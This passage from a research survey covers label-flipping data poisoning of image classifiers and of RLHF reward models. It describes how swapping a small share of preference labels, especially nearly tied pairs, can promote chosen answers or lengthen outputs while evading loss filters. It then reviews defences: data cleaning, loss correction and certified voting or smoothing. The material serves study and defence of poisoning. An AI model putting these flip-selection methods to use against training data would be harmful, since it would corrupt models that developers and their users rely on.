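All of Dey and Islam's conclusions come from CIFAR-10, one victim architecture, one budget of 1,500 flips and one trigger, the faint waves. They tried a second trigger, a small patch in one corner, but the attack reached only 32.4% success. Jha and colleagues had reported 99.9% with patches in all four corners. Dey and Islam also tested only the deletion of suspicious examples. Correcting the labels of those examples, or giving them less weight, might preserve more of the data.

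The first limitation Dey and Islam list is that the encoder, DINOv2, was trained on web pictures much like CIFAR-10's, though not on CIFAR-10's labels. Classifying each CIFAR-10 picture by the correct labels of its nearest neighbours in the DINOv2 features gives 96.3% accuracy, higher than the victim's own accuracy after training on correct labels. The encoder therefore supplies outside information about which pictures belong together, which the poisoned dataset lacks. On medical scans, satellite images or factory inspection pictures, DINOv2 may not place members of the same class close together, and the checks could then fail even though the encoder was not trained on any flipped labels.

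## Flipped preferences in the training of language models

Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. The label on each example records which answer the annotator preferred, so an annotator who deliberately reports the wrong one flips the label. Such a flip is harder to recognise than a picture of a ship labelled "frog", because preferences are partly a matter of taste, so an odd choice may be sincere.

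### How a reward model learns from pairs

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model, a network that gives each answer a numerical score. Further training then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The data contain only comparisons, so the developer needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the two rewards:

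P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

The per-sample loss is again the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. If g is the reward of the answer marked as preferred minus the reward of the other answer, the loss is

ℓ = log(1 + e^(−g)).

Suppose the two answers have rewards of 3 and 1 and the label marks the first as preferred. Then g is 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If an attacker swaps the pair, g becomes −2, the probability falls to 0.12 and the loss rises to 2.13. For any pair, a swap raises the loss by the reward gap, because log(1 + e^g) − log(1 + e^(−g)) = g. With a gap of only 0.2, the loss rises from 0.60 to 0.80.

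These figures assume that the reward model stays the same, but training on the swapped pairs will change it.

A preference pair has only one possible wrong label, unless the dataset allows ties. BadLabel chooses both the examples and their false classes, but here the attacker chooses only which pairs to swap. False labels on similar pairs cannot be spread over several classes, so the wrong label becomes the most common one once more than half the labels are false.

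### Promoting or demoting one answer

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who wants the reward model to rank a particular answer above or below the others. The attacker can flip a limited number of labels but cannot edit the answers. In most of the tests where the attacker tried to promote an answer, the target was the one that a reward model trained on clean data ranked lowest, which should be the hardest to promote.

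One of Wu and colleagues' data sources was a set of about 30,000 comparisons of how harmful two answers are. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, gave a success rate of 100% for both promotion and demotion. The attack used a simple rule based on how closely an answer resembles the target. They explain the result by repetition in the dataset, where many comparisons contain the same or similar answers. They ran the experiment only once because training was expensive.

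The damage carried over to the language model. In a test with a randomly chosen target, the trained model chose the target answer 93% of the time when the attacker had flipped 1% of the labels, and 99% of the time when it was 5%. Without an attack, it chose that answer less than 1% of the time.

Other kinds of data were less vulnerable. With Amazon product reviews, promotion succeeded fully after 5% of the labels were flipped. With simulated robots, flipping 10% of the labels gave a success rate of about 90% in one environment and just over 50% in two others. Overall test accuracy usually fell only slightly, so a developer who checked only that figure could miss the attack, as with a backdoor.

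A larger version of the safety dataset has about 330,000 comparisons from only 70 annotators, so four dishonest annotators could control nearly 6% of the labels. Wu and colleagues recommend using more annotators and taking a majority vote on each pair. If three of the 70 annotators, chosen at random, labelled each pair, the four attackers would have a majority on about 0.7% of pairs. That is still more than the 0.3% in the safety experiment, although the attackers could no longer choose which pairs they controlled.

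### Swapping pairs that are nearly tied

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) had earlier tested an attack with a broader aim, to make the language model write longer answers and so cost more to run. The attack flips the preference in pairs where the shorter answer won, so that the reward model learns to favour length. It avoids pairs where a clean reward model gives the two answers very different scores, because flipping those would do more harm to the language model's safety training.

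With 5% of the labels flipped, the victim model gave a longer answer than the clean model on 73.1% of prompts under the planned attack, and on 57.1% when the attacker chose at random among the pairs in which the shorter answer had won. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9% under the planned attack and to 13.7% under the random one. When the planned attack was not restricted to nearly tied pairs, the victim model gave the longer answer on 82.4% of prompts, but 16.7% of its answers were harmful.

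The restriction also affects the loss, because swapping the pairs with the smallest reward gap raises their loss least. BadLabel's flips should have unusually high loss under a network trained on clean data, whereas swaps of nearly tied pairs should have ordinary loss even under a reward model trained on clean data.

Ordinary mismatches between the reward model and the labels also help hide these swaps. The clean reward model's preferences matched only 69.9% of the safety labels on held-out pairs. Every mismatched pair has a loss above log 2, or 0.69, even without an attack. A swapped pair with a gap of 0.2 has a loss of 0.80, so it would be hard to pick out among them.

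### Loss filters against swapped pairs

Both teams tested a loss-based filter. Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of training pairs with the highest loss, which matched the share of flipped labels. The model still gave longer answers than the clean model on 65.3% of prompts. The attack had raised average length from 63 to 86 tokens, and filtering brought it down to 77, undoing about two fifths of the increase. But filtering raised the share of harmful answers further, from 9.9% to 12.0%.

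The filter in Wu and colleagues' tests trains a reward model, removes the pairs with the highest losses and trains again on the rest. It removes one and a half times as many pairs as the attacker may flip, a number that a real defender would not know. The filter had no significant effect on the attack on the safety data, and little effect in most of the robot tests and on the product reviews. On Atari games, it typically did about as well as ALIBI, the most consistent of the defences tested, though neither gave strong protection. ALIBI randomises labels during training and corrects for this statistically. On the product reviews, with 10% of the labels flipped, ALIBI reduced the success rate of promotion from 100% to about 60%.

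*Best-of-Venom* (2024) reports that detection does not work well against attackers who add new preference pairs instead of swapping existing ones, but that training the reward model and the language model on separate data reduced the effect of the attack.

These results show that the filters often failed, but not why. Wang and colleagues' and Wu and colleagues' main results don't include the loss distributions of swapped and correct pairs or the share of swapped pairs that the filter removed. The swapped pairs may have had low losses, or they may have had fairly high losses but been outnumbered by honest disagreements.

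The image experiments cannot fill this gap, because Wang and colleagues trained their reward model for only two epochs, starting from a language model already extensively pretrained on text. It is not known whether such a model learns swapped pairs before correct ones, as image networks did under BadLabel. Finding out would require recording the losses of both groups throughout training under a deliberate attack.

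### The same effect with fewer flips

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) asked how few labels an attacker needs to flip to produce a given reward model. They assumed that the attacker knows the whole dataset and the reward model's structure, and that the victim's training finds the best possible fit. They also assumed that the attacker can adjust the probability of each label continuously, which real annotators cannot do.

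In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of an answer. The labels then affect training only through the sum of feature differences between the preferred and rejected answers, so different sets of flips can lead to the same reward model. For example, if three pairs have feature differences of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), flipping the third label changes the sum by as much as flipping the first two together.

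Such substitutes are easier to find when the dataset has many more pairs than the reward model has features. Kusaka and colleagues tested this on an existing attack that flipped 5% of the labels to favour longer answers. On a dataset of about 74,000 pairs, their method needed 8% to 13% fewer flips, depending on the language model. On a dataset of about 161,000 pairs, it needed 20% to 30% fewer. It did not reduce the number of flips on a dataset of 3,820 pairs, where the features outnumbered the training pairs.

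On the largest dataset, reducing the number of flips weakened the attack. For one model, the attack had lengthened answers by 55% on average, but by only 27% after the reduction. The effect also shrank for the other two models. Real training evidently departs from the theory, which predicts the same reward model from fewer flips.

An attack with fewer flips is not necessarily harder to detect. If both features in the example above have a weight of 1, the reward gaps are 1, 1 and 2. Swapping the first two pairs gives each a loss of 1.31 under the original model, while swapping only the third gives it a loss of 2.13. Kusaka and colleagues measured the number of flips and the length of answers, but did not test in their main experiments whether a filter would catch the remaining flips.

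*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) looks for the fewest flips that bring a language model close to a chosen target model. It studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

### Cleaning preference data without an attacker

Research on cleaning preference data mostly concerns accidental errors. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four widely used datasets. They added no errors and simulated no attacker, so they tested the methods only on errors already in the data.

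One method trains eight reward models on the dataset itself and removes the pairs with the smallest average reward gap, where the gap is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's. Since the Bradley–Terry loss falls as the gap rises, this is in effect a loss filter and relies on the small-loss assumption. Another method uses six public reward models, none of them trained on the dataset for this purpose, and removes a pair if more than half of them give the rejected answer a higher reward.

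The table shows the average score of a language model's answers after DPO training on each version of the data. A separate reward model gave the scores, and higher is better.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Remove by reward gap | Remove by majority vote | Swap by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 6.33 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.89 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.48 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
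| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.53 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removal by majority vote scored highest on every dataset. The reward-gap filter helped much less, even at the best of four removal rates, and made results worse on UltraFeedback. One likely reason is that the public reward models had not been trained on the suspect labels. The number of judges may also matter, as Yeh and Li argue.

Swapping suspicious pairs usually did worse than removing them. When Yeh and Li examined a sample of the pairs that the vote had flagged, they found many with vague prompts or poor answers, which swapping cannot fix, and some with correct labels, which swapping makes wrong.

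Voting did not always help. With one alternative to DPO, removal by majority vote reduced the score on HelpSteer2 from 6.92 to 4.31. The evaluation also depends largely on a reward model, which may favour the same responses as the six used for voting. Since nobody knows the true preferences in these datasets, Yeh and Li could not measure how many wrong labels each method caught or how many correct ones it removed.

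It is unclear how well the vote would work against an attacker. Outside reward models could expose swaps where one answer is clearly better than the other, but they might disagree on nearly tied pairs. The benchmark does not test either case.

### Correcting the loss with a few clean labels

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate how unreliable the others are. The method applies to single answers marked good or bad, and the paper leaves pairs of answers to future work.

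CleanRM estimates two error rates for each answer x: μ(x), the probability that a good answer is marked bad, and ν(x), the probability that a bad one is marked good. It adjusts these estimates until the corrected labels, taken together with the content of the answers, resemble the trusted examples. It then replaces the loss on an answer marked good with

[(1 − ν)·ℓ_good − μ·ℓ_bad] / (1 − μ − ν),

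where ℓ_good and ℓ_bad are the losses under the two possible labels. For an answer marked bad, the formula exchanges the roles of the two labels and the two error rates.

Suppose both error rates are 0.2 and the model assigns a truly good answer a 0.9 probability of being good. The ordinary loss is 0.11 if the answer is labelled "good" and 2.30 if it is labelled "bad", and the corrected losses are −0.63 and 3.03. Since the answer is labelled "good" 80% of the time, the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.63) + 0.2 × 3.03, or about 0.11, the same as the ordinary loss under the true label. The correction therefore works on average without identifying which labels are wrong.

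In the experiments, 5% of the training examples kept trusted labels. The researchers randomly flipped labels in the rest, with a probability that varied from answer to answer. The table gives R² on clean test data, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. TrainRef is an earlier method that also uses trusted labels.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
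|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Co-teaching | 0.006 | 0.407 | 0.685 |
| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Co-teaching improved only modestly on training with no correction. CleanRM had the highest R² on all three datasets, but not the lowest mean absolute error on any of them. Estimating the error rates separately for each answer mattered, since using one rate for the whole dataset reduced R² on HelpSteer to 0.100. The better reward model also led to a safer language model in later training. On one safety benchmark, an eight-billion-parameter model scored 0.794 with CleanRM, compared with 0.665 with no correction.

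Pan and colleagues did not test labels an attacker had chosen. Their proof requires μ + ν to be below 1 for every answer, which is usually true of random errors. An attacker who reversed every label in a group of similar answers would make both rates 1 for that group, so the correction would not be valid there. If the attacker reversed only 30% of the group's labels, the formula could still apply, but the defender would need enough trusted examples from that group to estimate the rate.

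## Defences that limit the damage without finding the flips

CleanRM's loss correction can work without identifying the wrong labels, but it needs good estimates of the error rates. A certificate, which doesn't need these estimates, is a proof that a model's prediction for a given input would stay the same if an attacker changed any set of up to r training labels to any other values.

The proof doesn't use the loss of any label, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing flips that the victim model fits early. The proof also applies when the defender's dataset already contains flipped labels. If there are no more than r of them, the number the certificate allows, the model makes the same prediction it would have made after training on the correct labels. The defender never learns which labels were false, and has to judge whether the attacker could have changed more than r.

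A certified prediction can still be wrong. For example, a model that labels every input "ship" will do so after any number of flips. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certificates cover r flips. The median certificate below is the r at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

### Voting across groups of labels

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposes a general defence against poisoned data and a stronger version for attacks that change only labels.

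1. The defender sorts the training pictures by their pixel values and deals them out in that order into k groups. Labels play no part in this, so a flip cannot move a picture to another group.
2. An encoder learns features from all the pictures, without labels.
3. For each group, the defender trains a classifier on these features, using only that group's labels. The order of the examples and the random seed are fixed, so the same labels always give the same classifier.
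4. Each classifier votes on a new picture, and the class with the most votes wins. In a tie, the class with the lower index number wins.

A flipped label affects only the classifier for its own group, so it can change only one vote. The worst it can do is move a vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The prediction therefore survives any

⌊(n_c − max (n_c′ + t_c′)) / 2⌋

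flips, where n_c is the number of votes for the winning class c, the maximum runs over all other classes c′, and the brackets mean rounding down. The term t_c′ is 1 if class c′ has a lower index than c and would win a tie, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose there are 250 groups, and a picture of a frog gets 180 votes for "frog", 40 for "ship" and 30 for other classes. After 70 flips, the count could be 110 to 110. CIFAR-10 numbers its classes alphabetically, so "frog" wins the tie and the certificate covers 70 flips. If the vote counts for "frog" and "ship" were swapped, "frog" would still win the tie, so the certificate would cover only 69.

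The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10.

| Groups | Labels per group | Accuracy of one classifier (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Median certificate (flips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 89.06 | 90.89 | 25 |
| 250 | 200 | 86.25 | 90.33 | 124 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 75.83 | 89.02 | 392 |

No certificate of this kind can exceed half the number of groups, so a larger guarantee requires more groups, which leaves each classifier fewer labels to learn from. Going from 50 groups to 1,000 makes the individual classifiers much worse, but the vote makes up for most of the loss, and its accuracy falls by less than two percentage points.

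The encoder makes such small groups workable, and the defender can trust it only because the attacker has not tampered with the pictures. In the general version, where the attacker may also add or remove pictures, each classifier has to learn from its own group alone. With 50 groups on CIFAR-10, the median certificate covered nine insertions or deletions, and accuracy was 70.16%.

A defence can certify predictions against far more flips when the features already separate the classes. To tell handwritten 1s from 7s, Levine and Feizi sorted the pictures into two clusters without using labels, then took a vote of the 13,007 training labels to decide which cluster was which digit. Accuracy was 95.5%, and every correct prediction was certified against 5,952 flips, or 45.8% of the labels. The method assumes that each cluster corresponds to one digit.

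### Smoothing over labels

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) gave an earlier certificate in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*. Their method can be pictured as a defender making many copies of the training set, flipping each label in each copy with probability q, training a classifier on every copy and taking a majority vote. The copies already contain many random flips, so a few more from an attacker have little effect on which copies the defender is likely to see. If the majority is large enough, those few flips cannot overturn the vote.

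With two classes, and a share p of the copies voting for the winner, the prediction is safe from r flips as long as

r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q))].

Certifying ten flips with q = 0.1 requires an extremely lopsided vote, in which fewer than about one in 10¹⁶ copies predict the losing class. A calculation that takes more compute certifies roughly twice as many flips for the same vote, but even then nobody could train enough copies to check that the vote is lopsided enough.

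Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the training by using a linear classifier fitted by least squares. Its score for a new input is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs. The effect of random flips on this sum is easy to bound, so the defender can compute a guaranteed minimum for p without making any copies.

On CIFAR-10, with features from an encoder trained without the labels, certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips and stayed above 10%, the accuracy of random guessing, up to 427 flips. The Dogfish dataset has 1,800 training pictures of dogs and fish. An attacker who could choose new flips for each test picture changed an undefended network's answer on more than 99% of test pictures, using at most 23 flips for each. At 23 flips, the smoothed classifier was certifiably correct on 81.3% of test pictures.

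Smoothing lowered ordinary accuracy. On 1s and 7s, the smoothed classifier reached 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for an undefended one. On all ten digits, the smoothed classifier's accuracy was below 60%, according to Levine and Feizi.

### Exact certificates for very wide networks

Both certificates are cautious. They give a number of flips that is certainly safe, but the largest safe number may be much higher. An exact certificate finds that number, which requires solving the attacker's two-level problem completely.

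Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) solved this problem for small datasets in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*. They used a known result that an infinitely wide neural network, trained with a hinge-type loss, makes the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM) with a particular kernel. An SVM's solution satisfies a fixed set of equations and inequalities, which can replace the inner problem of training. This leaves a single optimisation problem with some yes-or-no variables, which standard software can solve exactly.

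They tested the method on graph neural networks, which classify items in a network of links, such as papers that cite each other. The models learned from 20 labels in a two-class version of the Cora-ML citation data. With one flip allowed, the best model was certifiably correct on 79.1% of test items, compared with 22.7% for a network that ignored the links. With four flips allowed, none of the models' predictions were certified.

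These figures are calculated as if the attacker could choose different flips for each test item, but a real attacker must choose one set of flips for the whole test set. Sabanayagam and colleagues also computed how many predictions a single set could change. With four flips, more than 40% of predictions were still guaranteed not to change for all the graph networks they compared. The per-item certificates can therefore greatly overstate the harm that one poisoned dataset would do.

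The method analyses a network without changing how it trains, so it does not reduce clean accuracy. However, the computation it needs grows so fast with the number of labels that the method is practical only for a few hundred. For networks of finite width, the guarantee holds only with high probability, and only if the network is wide enough.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, made exact certificates practical for CIFAR-10. They regularise the SVM so strongly that every training example has the same weight whatever the labels are. With two classes, a prediction is then the sign of

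Σ yᵢQᵢ,

where yᵢ is the label of training example i, +1 or −1, and Qᵢ is its similarity to the test input. The attacker's best plan is to flip the labels that contribute most to the winning side. If five labels contribute 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the total is 15. Flipping the largest reduces it to 5, and flipping the next reduces it to −3, so the prediction survives one flip but not two.

The multi-class version of this model still had non-trivial certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 1,000 flips, while Levine and Feizi's voting method could not certify any image beyond 500. Mohgaonkar and colleagues concede that such strong regularisation may not be best for clean accuracy, though they describe the accuracy as competitive.

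They also improved the certificate for voting. Levine and Feizi assume that one flip is enough to change a group's vote. If the defender can compute how many flips each group's classifier withstands, the guarantee can be much larger. With ten groups, the older rule could never certify more than five flips, but on CIFAR-10 the new one certified a median of 219. With 1,000 groups, the same kind of classifier reached 173. Both are below Levine and Feizi's 392, which came from different classifiers, so the main benefit is that the defender needs far fewer groups.

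### Certified budgets and attack budgets

The table sets the certificates for CIFAR-10 beside the numbers of labels that attackers changed in the experiments on BadLabel and FLIP.

| Attack or certificate | Flips | Share of labels | Result at that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadLabel at its lowest rate | 10,000 | 20% | Undefended accuracy peaks at 76.76% |
| FLIP, trucks to deer | 1,500 | 3% | 99.7% attack success |
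| FLIP, trucks to deer | 1,000 | 2% | 99.4% attack success |
| Mohgaonkar and colleagues, one wide model | 1,000 | 2% | Certified accuracy still non-trivial |
| Levine and Feizi, 1,000 groups | 392 | 0.8% | 50% certified accuracy |
| FLIP, trucks to deer | 300 | 0.6% | 54.9% attack success |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | 175 | 0.35% | 50% certified accuracy |

None of these certificates covers BadLabel's 10,000 flips or FLIP's 1,500. But the vote across 1,000 groups covers 300 flips, the size of FLIP's smallest attack, for more than half of ordinary test pictures.

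Voting certificates can also apply to backdoors if the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains. A picture of a truck with FLIP's faint waves is then like any other test picture, and the votes on it determine how many flips it can withstand. The published medians are for pictures without a trigger, so they don't show how many triggered trucks would be safe.

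An attack that flips more labels than the certified number may still fail. Jha and colleagues chose FLIP's labels to steer a single network trained on the whole dataset, so a vote among 1,000 small classifiers might well withstand 1,500 of them. But an experiment would show this only for the flips it tested, and a different set of 1,500 might still succeed.

No method that has only the pictures and their labels can guarantee protection against every possible set of 10,000 flips on CIFAR-10. With 5,000 flips, an attacker could exchange the labels "ship" and "frog" on half the pictures in each of those classes, leaving no majority to show which name is correct. FLIP's 1,500 flips are below this limit, but a defender using Levine and Feizi's rule would need at least 3,000 groups to guarantee protection against them, and each group would have only about 17 labels, fewer than two per class.

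### Small guarantees that an attacker cannot plan around

The main objection to certificates is that they guarantee little and reduce accuracy. The guarantee fails for half of CIFAR-10's test pictures before an attacker has changed 1% of the labels. Levine and Feizi's most robust voting ensemble has an accuracy of 89.02%, about three points below the 92.38% that Jha and colleagues' network reached on correct labels, although the two models differ in other ways. An ordinary network may be the better model on clean data or against a weak attack.

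An attacker who learns how a certified defence works cannot undo its guarantee. When Dey and Islam's attacker knew about the class-prototype check, he could find 579 flips that passed it. No attacker can do the same against a certificate for 392 flips, because the proof covers every set of 392. Knowing the defence helps the attacker only if he can change more than 392 labels, or change something other than labels.

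The small budgets that voting tolerates may partly reflect a limit on all defences. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poison any method can tolerate. If the conjecture is true, voting across groups comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided that each group's classifier learns as much as possible from its few examples. The conjecture is unproven, and the constant factor could be large in practice.

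None of the label-only certificates hold if the attacker also edits the pictures. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) handles attackers who change the labels of some training examples and also alter those examples' inputs by a limited amount. On 1s and 7s, its certificates cover attacks on up to 3.5% of the training set, or about 455 pictures, but reaching that level requires the defender to add a lot of random noise to both the pictures and the labels.
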